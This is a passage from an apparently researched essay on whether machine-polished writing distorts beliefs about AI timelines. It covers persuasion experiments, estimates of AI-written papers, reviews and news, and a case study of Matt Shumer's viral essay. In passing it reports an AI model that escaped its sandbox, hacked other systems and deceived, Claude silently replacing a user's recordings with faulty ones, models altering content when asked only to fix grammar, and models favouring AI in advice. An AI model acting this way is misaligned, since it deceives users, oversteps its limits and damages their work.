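Models may also favour AI in what they write. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, what to invest in or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. That could be good advice, so they also had the models estimate salaries. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the estimate by about 10%, although the real AI jobs in the matched pairs paid only 2.7% more.

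Trabelsi and colleagues also cite an earlier survey by Bojic and colleagues, in which models were more positive than people about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Someone who asks a model an open question about AI might therefore get an answer that exaggerates AI's importance and plays down its dangers. None of these experiments measured whether such answers change readers' timelines.

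### Experts and forecasters

Experts seem harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Each read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about advanced technology: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an essay by the technologist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that very advanced AI is too far away to worry about.

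Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect. Field takes this as evidence that experts hold robust worldviews that resist new arguments, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With so few, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two passages only if it was at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for a short text. The experts also had less to learn from some passages than others. Most worked in machine learning, but only 21% knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation.

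A much longer debate changed forecasters' views only a little. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament on existential risks in which 169 forecasters disagreed widely about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and 11 experts who were worried about one. They spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried expert 31.

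In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. These changes are much closer in size when measured in odds, which were multiplied by 1.2 for the sceptics and 0.75 for the worried group, than in percentage points. Both were tiny compared with the gap between the groups, whose odds still differed by a factor of about 200 at the end.

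Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the debate. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates cited growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap between them. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

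Focus groups suggest that some of the public feel the same way. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which Americans reacted to messages about AI risk. In the first, warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its restricted environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. The firm reports a sizable persuasive effect, but it gives no figures, had no control group and also changed other parts of the script.

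An actual incident is better evidence of danger than a warning from someone who sells the technology, so it may have justified a larger shift in beliefs. But the incident also makes a better story, and many participants compared it to science-fiction films.

### What differed between the texts

None of these studies isolates the effect of prose quality. In those that compared different texts, the content nearly always changed along with the presentation:

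| Study | What differed between groups | Same facts? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Which argument people read | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Subject of the headlines, all in one style | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Positive or negative paragraph | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Scientist or news article named as source | Yes, but the prose was almost identical |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Subject of the conversation, and which model took part | No |
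| Field | Passages by four different authors | No |

The studies of the Harvard event and the forecasters' project have no second text to compare, because all participants heard the same discussion at the event or took part in the same debate in the project. Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* has the same problem. It measured awareness before and after people saw news items or videos about AI risk.

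Two other studies came closer to testing presentation. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about an identifiable person increased it more than those with statistics about many people. This difference could be distortion, since one person's case is normally weaker evidence of the size of a risk than statistics are. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the two kinds of story gave readers different information, and someone can become more concerned about a harm without thinking it more likely.

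The other study, Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, compared frightening and hopeful articles about existential risk in a sample of 1,200 Americans. The frightening version raised perceived risk most, and the hopeful one increased support for regulation most, partly because it made regulation seem more likely to work. Roniger wrote the articles and tried to keep them comparable, but acknowledges that they differed in more than emotional tone. An article that explains how regulation could succeed gives readers a reason to support it, whatever the article's tone.

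Some message tests measure whether a message could mobilise people rather than whether they believe it, and a message can fail to mobilise people who fully accept it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give people the same claims about AI timelines in plain and machine-polished prose. Researchers could start with drafts by many writers, some arguing that AI will outperform human experts by 2030 and some arguing that it won't, and have a model improve the wording of each. Two people who don't know which version is which would then list every claim, number and hedge in both, and the researchers would discard any pair whose lists did not match. They would need this check because models change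 content even when told only to correct grammar.

The experiment should also give half of the readers in each group strong evidence and the other half weak evidence. Each article could rest on a forecasting method with a stated record on yes-or-no questions, so that researchers can calculate the warranted shift in belief. A method that is right 60% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, provides evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. One that is right six times out of seven provides a ratio of 6. If the method predicts that AI will outperform experts by 2030, a reader who starts at 20% should end at 27% with the weaker method or 60% with the stronger one, as in the earlier examples.

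Readers would give a probability before and after reading. Suppose the averages for people who start at 20% came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Plain text | Polished text | Warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 27% | 32% | 27% |
| Strong evidence | 45% | 50% | 60% |

Polish adds five points in both rows. With weak evidence it creates five points of distortion, and with strong evidence it reduces readers' shortfall from 15 points to 10. Researchers who tested only one strength of evidence could easily conclude that polish is always harmful or always helpful.

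Two more groups would be useful. One would read nothing and answer twice, to show how much estimates drift on their own. The other would read drafts that a model had polished without anyone checking the content. Comparing that group with readers of the matched polished versions would show how much of the effect comes from changed claims.

The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

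n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

SD is the standard deviation of the changes in people's estimates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a difference of 3 points when the standard deviation is 20:

n = 2 × 7.84 × 400 ÷ 9 ≈ 697

To detect a difference of 3 points, each group needs about 700 people, or 2,800 for the four main groups. This assumes a standard deviation of 20 points, which makes the difference 0.15 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 30, each group would need nearly 1,600. Brodeur and colleagues planned for at least 394 per group because they aimed to detect a larger difference, 0.20 standard deviations.

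The effect may also be smaller than three points. The AI-assisted political paragraphs had an advantage of 1.41 points, and detecting a difference that small would take about 3,150 people per group. With 700 per group, researchers would miss it about three times out of four. If they combined the strong-evidence and weak-evidence groups to estimate the average effect of polish, they could detect an effect of about 2.1 points with the same 2,800 people.

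The most informative test is whether polish widens the gap between how much strong and weak evidence change readers' beliefs. If polish helps people understand an argument, it should make strong evidence more persuasive without doing the same for weak evidence. If it only makes claims feel true, it should also raise belief when the evidence is weak. Detecting a 3-point change in that gap would require about 1,400 people in each of four groups (polished or unpolished text, with strong or weak evidence). The total of roughly 5,600 is about half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their experiments on headlines.

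## How much writing about AI is machine-written, and what polish now signals

If machine-polished prose misleads each reader a little, its effect on public opinion depends on how much of it people read. The amount also determines what readers can still infer from polish. Researchers have estimated the machine-written share of computer science papers, peer reviews and newspaper articles, but the estimates depend heavily on the detection method.

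### How detectors work

One approach estimates the machine-written share of a whole collection without judging any single text. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how often words occur in papers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and in similar model-written text, then looked for the mixture of the two that best matched newer papers. For example, if a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of machine sentences and 2% of sentences in new papers, a model probably wrote about a quarter of the sentences in the new papers (0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%). The real method combines many words. In tests on collections with a known machine-written share, its estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points.

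Other tools judge individual texts. Most recent estimates come from Pangram, a commercial detector trained on human and machine writing. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, explains in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (2026) that Pangram divides a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words. It flags every window it rates more than 75% likely to contain machine-written text.

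Old papers provide a test for false alarms because people wrote nearly all of them. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) ran both methods on computer science abstracts from 2020 to 2022. Pangram flagged none. The word-counting method wrongly estimated that a model had written 13.1% of the abstracts of review papers (which summarise other people's research) and 1.9% of the rest, so the paper corrected its later estimates for this.

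The test is less informative about current writing. Contaldi (2026) points out in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* that detectors drift as models change and authors adapt how they use those models.

Detectors also miss a lot of light editing. NeurIPS tried Pangram on passages from ten papers published in 2022, and it flagged none that a model had only proofread or lightly copy-edited, and none in which a model had written the last 20% or less. Pangram would probably also miss an edit that removed only a "perhaps", so its figures mostly count heavier use.

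### Papers about AI

Researchers in AI usually post their papers on arXiv, a website for work not yet peer reviewed. Liang and colleagues estimated that by September 2024, language models had written or substantially changed 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts there, compared with 7.7% in mathematics. For 2025, Elazar and Antoniak report that the AI-text detector Pangram flagged the abstracts of 43.3% of computer science review papers and 23.3% of other computer science papers.

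These shares fell to about 26% and 16% in a check of the full text of the flagged papers. Some authors apparently use a model mainly for the abstract, which is the part most people read. Among ten areas of computer science, the flagged share was highest in Computers and Society, where much of the academic argument about AI's effects on society appears. It was 20.2% there over the whole study, compared with 9.9% in machine learning.

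In October 2025 arXiv began requiring computer science review papers and position papers (which argue for a view) to be peer-reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before it would consider them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers without new results. arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and was enforcing existing rules more strictly, not making new ones.

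Elazar and Antoniak object that arXiv published no figures to support its decision. They agree that machine-written papers make up a larger share of reviews than of other papers, but they point out that there are far fewer reviews. From the abstracts, they estimate that computer science had about 4,800 machine-written review papers in 2025 and 26,800 machine-written papers of other kinds. They could only study papers that arXiv had posted, so if moderators were already rejecting many machine-written reviews, the problem was worse than these estimates reflect. The rule also affects some fields much more than others. By their count, review and position papers make up nearly half of Computers and Society but only 2.4% of computer vision, so the rule also keeps out much human-written argument about AI.

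Submission counts are a poor substitute for detecting machine-written papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. arXiv then limited how many papers each person could submit, but submissions reached another record in October, at 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). Contaldi found that submissions in many fields rose suddenly above trend from about the start of 2026, after companies released models that can work for long periods without supervision. The rise was largest in mathematics and absent from arXiv's main AI category, where submissions had already been growing by 47% a year. Growth in papers about AI may therefore have more to do with the boom in AI research than with machine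 writing.

The position papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 are probably the closest of these collections to public argument about AI. The organisers required authors to write the papers themselves, using AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes. Pangram nevertheless flagged every window in 28.2% of the 969 submissions, up from 8.2% the year before.

That figure depends on the size of the windows:

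| Share of a paper's windows flagged | Windows of 250–350 words | Windows of about 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| At least half | 70.5% of papers | 62.3% of papers |
| At least 90% | 42.7% | 12.7% |
| All | 28.2% | 2.2% |

A few machine-written sentences can cause a large window to be flagged, so the left column may overstate the use of AI. The right column understates it, because Pangram missed some machine-written text when the organisers tested it on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT. It flagged an average of 91% of the smaller windows and did not flag every window in any paper. The organisers rejected 178 submissions outright and, for another 123, asked the authors for evidence that they had followed the rules.

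### Peer reviews

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, analysed about 70,000 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. Emi works for the company that sells Pangram, so independent checks matter.

One check supports the figure. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found 58 cases in which authors had accused a reviewer of using AI, and Pangram had flagged 50 of those reviews as entirely machine-written. But authors complain about blatant cases, which are the easiest to detect, and some may have looked up Pangram's published results before complaining.

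Another check shows how much estimates depend on what counts as machine-written. *Sem-Detect* (2026) applied two detectors to the reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. A Pangram detector classified 24% of the reviews as machine-written, 32% as human reviews that a model had refined and 44% as human. The paper's own detector gave 5%, 61% and 34%. Both detectors found some machine involvement in more than half of the reviews, but their results differed on how often a person had supplied the content.

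Abdulhai and colleagues compared the ICLR reviews that Pangram had labelled as machine-written with the human ones. The machine-written reviews scored papers one point higher on average. They also put less weight on clarity and significance, and more on reproducibility, scalability and practical use.

The models may not have caused the higher scores, because reviewers chose whether to use one. Reviewers who have a model write their review may be more lenient anyway, or may be short of time and reluctant to write the detailed criticism that a low score requires. If the models did cause the difference, one machine-written review would raise a paper's average score by a quarter of a point. ICLR papers receive about four reviews each, so if 21% of reviews are machine-written and spread at random, about 61% of papers get at least one (1 − 0.79⁴).

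Acceptance by a good conference is one of the few signs of quality for someone who can't judge a paper about AI themselves. Generous machine-written reviews would make acceptance less informative. But reviewers who give less weight to clarity may be less impressed by polish, so we can't assume that machine-written reviews favour machine-written papers.

### Newspapers

Most people are more likely to read about AI in the news than in research papers. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles as wholly or partly machine-written. The share was 16.1% for science and technology articles and 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000. Two of the co-authors,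 Emi and Spero, are from Pangram.

False positives can explain very little of the 9.1%. An independent test put Pangram's false positive rate at 0.08%, which would mean that about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles were flagged wrongly. False positives matter more where machine writing is rare. Pangram flagged 0.7% of news articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and at the same error rate about one in nine of those flags would be wrong.

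Opinion articles in the same three newspapers had a much higher rate, at 4.5%. Guest writers, including senators and chief executives, wrote many of the flagged articles. Most of the opinion pieces that Pangram flagged between 2022 and 2025 mixed human and machine text. Readers would seldom know this, because only seven of the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues examined from the larger collection disclosed the use of AI.

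These figures may already be too low. In another NeurIPS track, which covers datasets and evaluations, the share of submissions with at least half their windows flagged rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. Newspapers may not have changed as fast, but an estimate from summer 2025 is an unreliable guide to what people read now.

### Why polish used to be informative

Readers can learn something about a writer from polish if good writers find it easier to produce than bad ones do. Economists call this costly signalling, and the classic account is Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*. In Spence's main example, employers can't observe ability directly, but if able people find it easier to get a degree, a degree is evidence of ability even if the course taught them nothing useful.

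The same reasoning applies to an article about AI. Suppose that being taken for an expert is worth 10 hours of work to a writer. An expert needs four hours to produce a clear, well-organised article, and someone who barely understands the subject needs 15. Only the expert will make the effort, so readers can infer expertise from the result. In general, the signal works when:

cost to the expert < benefit of being believed < cost to the non-expert

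Now suppose a language model lets either of them produce the article in one hour. Both will use it, and although the expert's article is as good as before, readers can no longer recognise it by its polish.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this change on Freelancer.com, where employers post jobs and workers send written applications. They measured how closely each application was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models became available, but not afterwards. A tailored application had been evidence that the worker had read the job description carefully and was probably good, until a model could write one in seconds.

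Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market to simulate what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since real applications may still reveal something about ability.

The employers in this study don't seem to have been fooled for long. They stopped paying for a signal that had lost its meaning, and the harm came from having less information. Readers of AI forecasts could end up in the same position, giving careful writers too little credit rather than careless ones too much. But employers soon find out whether a worker they hired was any good. Without that feedback, readers of forecasts may keep relying on polish long after it stops being informative.

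Polish was never a perfect signal of good research, because even good researchers find it harder to write well in a second language. If models make this easier, readers may give those researchers' work the attention it deserves.

### Complex writing and weak papers

The best evidence that writing style has become less informative in research comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 2.1 million papers posted to arXiv and two other websites between January 2018 and June 2024. To find the ones written with a model's help, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its wording with the originals, and looked for the same pattern in later abstracts.

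They measured the writing's complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is closely related to the Flesch–Kincaid formula. For papers posted since the start of 2023, they measured quality by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

Papers written with a model's help used more complex language. Among papers written without one, more complex language went with a higher chance of publication, but among assisted papers it went with a lower chance. This reversal appeared on all three websites, and it remained when Kusumegi and colleagues accounted for each paper's field and the month it was posted. They also found it when they measured only syllables per word or counted promotional language.

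Publication is an imperfect measure of quality because many good papers take longer than 18 months to get through peer review, and the most recent papers in the data had far less time than that. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore repeated the test on all 7,243 papers submitted to the ICLR 2024 conference, using reviewers' scores instead of publication, and found the same reversal. But reviewers may have recognised machine-written prose and disliked it, so a low score does not necessarily mean weak research.

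Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak work. They correctly note that their study does not establish cause and effect. One possible explanation is that complex language reflects command of a difficult subject in papers written without a model, but in assisted papers mostly shows how much of the writing the author left to the model. Authors who leave it nearly everything may also be less careful in their research.

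Complex language is also different from ease of reading. The paper shows that complex language has lost value as a sign of expertise, but it doesn't test whether clear prose has lost value too. The earlier calculation, in which readers learned almost nothing from ease of reading once nearly every claim was easy to read, therefore remains hypothetical.

Most readers don't know whether a model helped to write a paper, so what complexity tells them depends on the mixture. Suppose that half of unassisted papers and three-quarters of assisted ones use complex language, and that they are published at these rates (all the numbers are invented):

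| | Complex language | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 50% published | 40% published |
| Written with a model's help | 30% published | 40% published |

If no one used a model, complex papers would have a ten-point advantage. If a fifth of papers were assisted, the advantage would shrink to about 4.5 points (44.5% against 40%). If half were assisted, complex papers would do two points worse than plain ones (38% against 40%). A reader who still trusted complex language would then do slightly worse than one who ignored complexity.

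Another result from the same paper is less certain. Researchers who started using a model posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the website, than similar researchers who had not. Contaldi describes an objection to how Kusumegi and colleagues dated the start of model use. They counted a researcher as a user from the first paper their detector flagged, and researchers are more likely to be flagged in months when they post many papers. The same method can show a rise in output even with false starting dates chosen as a test. This objection does not affect the finding about complex language.

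The data also end before the release of models that reason at length before answering. Newer models may write in a less recognisable style or help authors do better research, so the relationship could since have weakened or reversed again.

### What a machine-written label leaves open

A detector can't show whether a text misled anyone. Contaldi had a model collect and analyse the data and write the first draft of the paper on arXiv submissions, and says so at the start. A reader who accepts its conclusions because the data support them has made no mistake. The NeurIPS organisers acknowledge that they often can't distinguish authors who used AI extensively but responsibly from those who did not. The CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv may suspend authors for a year if their papers contain unchecked output from a model, such as references to papers that don't exist.

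The newspaper study offers some evidence of harm. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41% of the articles labelled as machine-written, about eight times the rate in human-written news. Newspapers that publish machine-written articles may check facts less carefully in general, so AI may not account for the whole difference. Even if it does, an invented detail in an article about a local business wouldn't change anyone's view of AI risk.

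Machine-polished text can be common and still have a small average effect. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than human-written ones. If a fifth of what someone reads is machine-polished and each of those texts has the same effect, the average text moves them about 0.3 points further than if people had written everything. That average would be misleading if a few machine-written texts attract most of the readers. These studies count each paper or article once, regardless of how many people read it, and they don't cover the blogs and forums where much of the argument about AI timelines takes place.

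## A viral essay about AI and the record of AI forecasts

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, published an essay of about 5,000 words called "Something Big Is Happening". He argued that AI was about to transform most office work and that few people were ready. According to Wikipedia, the essay has reportedly drawn more than 80 million views. Shumer has said that AI helped him write it.

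### How Shumer used AI

Shumer described his method to an interviewer in *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026). He gave a language model articles that he thought made the case well, told it where he agreed and disagreed, and had it generate dozens of questions for him to answer. He spent over an hour on the first round, then repeated the process until he had a large file of his opinions. TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises another interview, identifies the model as Claude and reports that Shumer wrote the first draft himself, then used Claude again for criticism and help with wording.

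The opinions seem to be Shumer's own, though some of the phrasing is Claude's. Without the earlier drafts, we can't tell whether Claude made any claim bolder. The essay warns that nothing people do on a computer is safe "in the medium term" and that the process has "already started". Shumer was more cautious in an interview, saying that AI might not affect people within a year but would at some point. *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* quotes his argument that people would deserve a warning even if there were only a 20% chance of all this happening, though 20% was not his own estimate. People often speak more carefully under questioning than they write, so Claude may not have caused the difference.

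Editing definitely made one of Shumer's forecasts vaguer rather than more certain. The original essay gives other people's forecasts of one to five years or less, and Shumer adds that he thinks "'less' is more likely", as quoted in Fortune's *The flawed assumptions behind Matt Shumer's viral X post*. In the shorter version that Fortune published, he writes only that he sees "more disruption, and soon".

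### What the essay offers as evidence

The essay's main claims rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Support in the essay | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| AI can complete longer and longer tasks | METR's figures | Measurement |
| AI now helps to build its successors | A statement by OpenAI about its model GPT-5.3 Codex | Company statement |
| AI does Shumer's technical work better than he could | His account of having it build apps | Anecdote |
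| AI is becoming able to do lawyers' work | A conversation with a law firm's managing partner | Anecdote |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years | A prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic | Forecast |
| Most people are about to be caught unprepared | A comparison with February 2020, just before COVID lockdowns | Analogy |

The essay's strongest part is its use of METR's measurement, which estimates how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. *Something Big Is Happening*, a summary of the longer original, gives the essay's figure as a doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 in a year. The faster end has held up well. In April 2026, two of the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months.

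In *Something Big Is Being Sold*, Kumar checked the essay claim by claim and found almost nothing false but much missing context. For example, METR's figure is for tasks that AI completes only half the time. This matters because Shumer also writes that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do that task near perfectly in six months. If METR's trend continues, the tasks AI can complete half the time will become about 1.8 to 2.8 times longer in six months. AI should also become more reliable at any given task, but the trend gives no reason to expect near perfection that soon.

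OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3 Codex was "instrumental in creating itself" also sounds stronger than the facts behind it. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) calls the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement. OpenAI had used the model for tasks such as debugging, managing deployments and handling test results, much as other software companies were starting to do.

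Shumer's account of his own work is more vivid than either of these. He describes an app he wants, leaves for four hours, and returns to find that AI has written tens of thousands of lines of code and clicked through the app to test it. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, answers with an anecdote about an app that used an English teacher's recordings of speech sounds. Claude deleted the recordings and replaced them with artificial ones that were all subtly wrong. Two anecdotes can't establish how often AI succeeds. But Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, agrees that something had recently changed and that the newest systems could do more by themselves. In April the AI Futures Project wrote that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". So a reader who concluded that AI had become much better at programming was right.

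The inference from programming to other jobs is weaker. Shumer told the interviewer that AI companies have concentrated on code, so programmers see about a year early what everyone else will get. For example, he said, a model at level 50 in code might be at level 20 in law, and the next model at 100 and 50. These numbers are invented, but the idea is reasonable and gives some grounds for expecting change in other jobs. However, a program can run its own tests, as Shumer's app did, whereas flaws in a contract may not appear until a dispute years later.

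For jobs in general, the essay relies mostly on Amodei's prediction and adds that many people in the industry think it is conservative. Kumar points out that the heads of other AI companies disagreed with Amodei. A reader who knew this should have been less persuaded by the essay's claim about jobs.

The comparison with COVID adds no evidence about AI. It recalls a time when a few worried people were right and nearly everyone else was wrong, but a fair comparison would also include false alarms. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, adds that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, whereas regulation, purchasing decisions, legal liability and slow-moving organisations stand in the way of AI. The analogy does fairly show that steady doubling is easy to ignore in its early stages, but the METR figures also illustrate this.

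### Critics and defenders

Many critics thought the essay was an advertisement. Shumer's company sells an AI writing assistant, and he tells readers to pay for AI tools and follow him for advice about which to use. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes Tim Rice of the Daily Wire, who mocked him as a man who sells AI tools and tells everyone that the only way out is to buy them. The tools Shumer recommends are Claude and ChatGPT, which other companies make, but he would still benefit from more interest in AI. That incentive makes his testimony weaker evidence, because a warning someone would give whether or not it was true has a likelihood ratio of 1, but it doesn't make his claims false.

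Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, accept that AI can complete long and complex tasks very quickly. They object to the viral essay's tone and to the rest of its conclusions, which they call irresponsible. Most of the critics likewise dispute what follows from AI's new abilities more than the abilities themselves.

Defenders valued the essay for being easy to read. In *Love It If We Made It*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler called it a pretty good overview for the general reader, mainly because it was "digestible", unlike a recent essay by Amodei. Shumer said he wanted to write something his parents could follow, since most good writing on the subject was "for nerds by nerds". The newsletter Tangle told its readers that the essay was long but worth their time.

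These critics and defenders could both be right. A clear essay can teach people that AI has improved more than they realised, and also persuade them of a conclusion about jobs that it barely supports. In *The "world" according to AI pushers*, Nahman gives a rare first-hand account of the essay's emotional effect. Nahman read it in bed with a tightening chest, and learned only later of reports that Shumer had exaggerated the performance of his own models. Nahman also thought a language model had very clearly co-written the essay.

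### Does the essay's success show what AI can do?

Some defenders saw the essay's popularity as evidence for its thesis. Mediaite quotes the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle, who argued that if "AI-generated word salad" could convince people that AI would be the biggest disruption since fire, then "you should update your priors in favor of AI being incredibly disruptive". Shumer made the argument more modestly, telling the interviewer that an AI-assisted text with millions of views was "clearly good enough".

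The argument is somewhat persuasive as a claim about writing, because a person working with Claude produced an essay that millions of people wanted to share. But it's unclear how much Claude contributed, since Shumer supplied the opinions and spent hours on the work, and nobody knows how well a version written without AI would have done.

Popularity is also a poor measure of quality. Fortune (2026) reports that a later warning about AI, by Jacob Coxon, passed 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. The article attributes the difference to the political mood more than to the argument. We hear about the AI-assisted essay that succeeded but not about the many that almost nobody read, so one success is weak evidence of how reliably AI can help write another.

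The argument is much weaker as evidence about jobs. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI would be good enough to help write a hugely popular essay if it will replace most office workers within five years, and an 80% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, which would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of that replacement from 20% to about 23%. Someone who had already used a chatbot to write should raise their estimate even less, because they already knew that AI writes well.

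McArdle's argument also depends on the essay having convinced people despite being poorly argued. If it did, that shows AI can help spread weak arguments. This would be disruptive in its own way, but it would give readers a reason to discount such essays.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the essay convinced people. The view count comes from X, whose figures the interviewer describes as not always reliable. It also includes people who gave up on the roughly 20-minute essay after a paragraph, people who already agreed and people who shared it to make fun of it. A survey asking the same questions about jobs and timelines before and after publication could have helped, but other news that week would also have affected the answers, including the release of the new models that prompted Shumer to write.

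### Which way the forecasts were wrong

Whether essays like Shumer's bring people's beliefs closer to the truth depends partly on where those beliefs start. Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts gives the most direct evidence:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
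| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
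| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (most forecasters) | None so far |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. One reason Todd gives is that scores on such tests tend to multiply rather than rise by a fixed number of points. A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, but people are tempted to equate it with a rise from 10% to 12%.

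The last row matters most for Shumer's essay. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve but have been roughly right so far about its effect on the economy. The essay moved readers in the right direction if it led them to expect better AI, but not if it led them to expect mass unemployment by the end of 2026. However, Amodei's one-to-five-year period has not ended, and Shumer acknowledged that the effects would take some time to spread through the economy.

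Other records are less one-sided. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey predicted the 2025 FrontierMath result almost exactly, while Todd's forecast for that test was far too low. Their forecasts were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression from Todd. This anonymous website grades the "loudest" public predictions about AI, and it had settled five by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four that did not come true by their deadlines included predictions that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that radiologists would become obsolete.

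Five predictions are far too few to give a success rate, especially when they were chosen for being bold. But the two records are compatible. Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most of the ledger's failures concern AI replacing people or surpassing them in general, whereas the biggest surprises Todd found were in test scores and mathematics. People who mainly read bold predictions by company leaders may therefore expect too much too soon, even though the public as a whole expects too little.

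### New evidence about the pace of progress

The AI Futures Project's shorter timelines are a different kind of evidence because they are new forecasts that nobody can score yet. They do show informed people changing their minds quickly for a stated reason. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group's timelines had shortened only slightly as of August 2026. Less than three months later, all the forecasters in the November update expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

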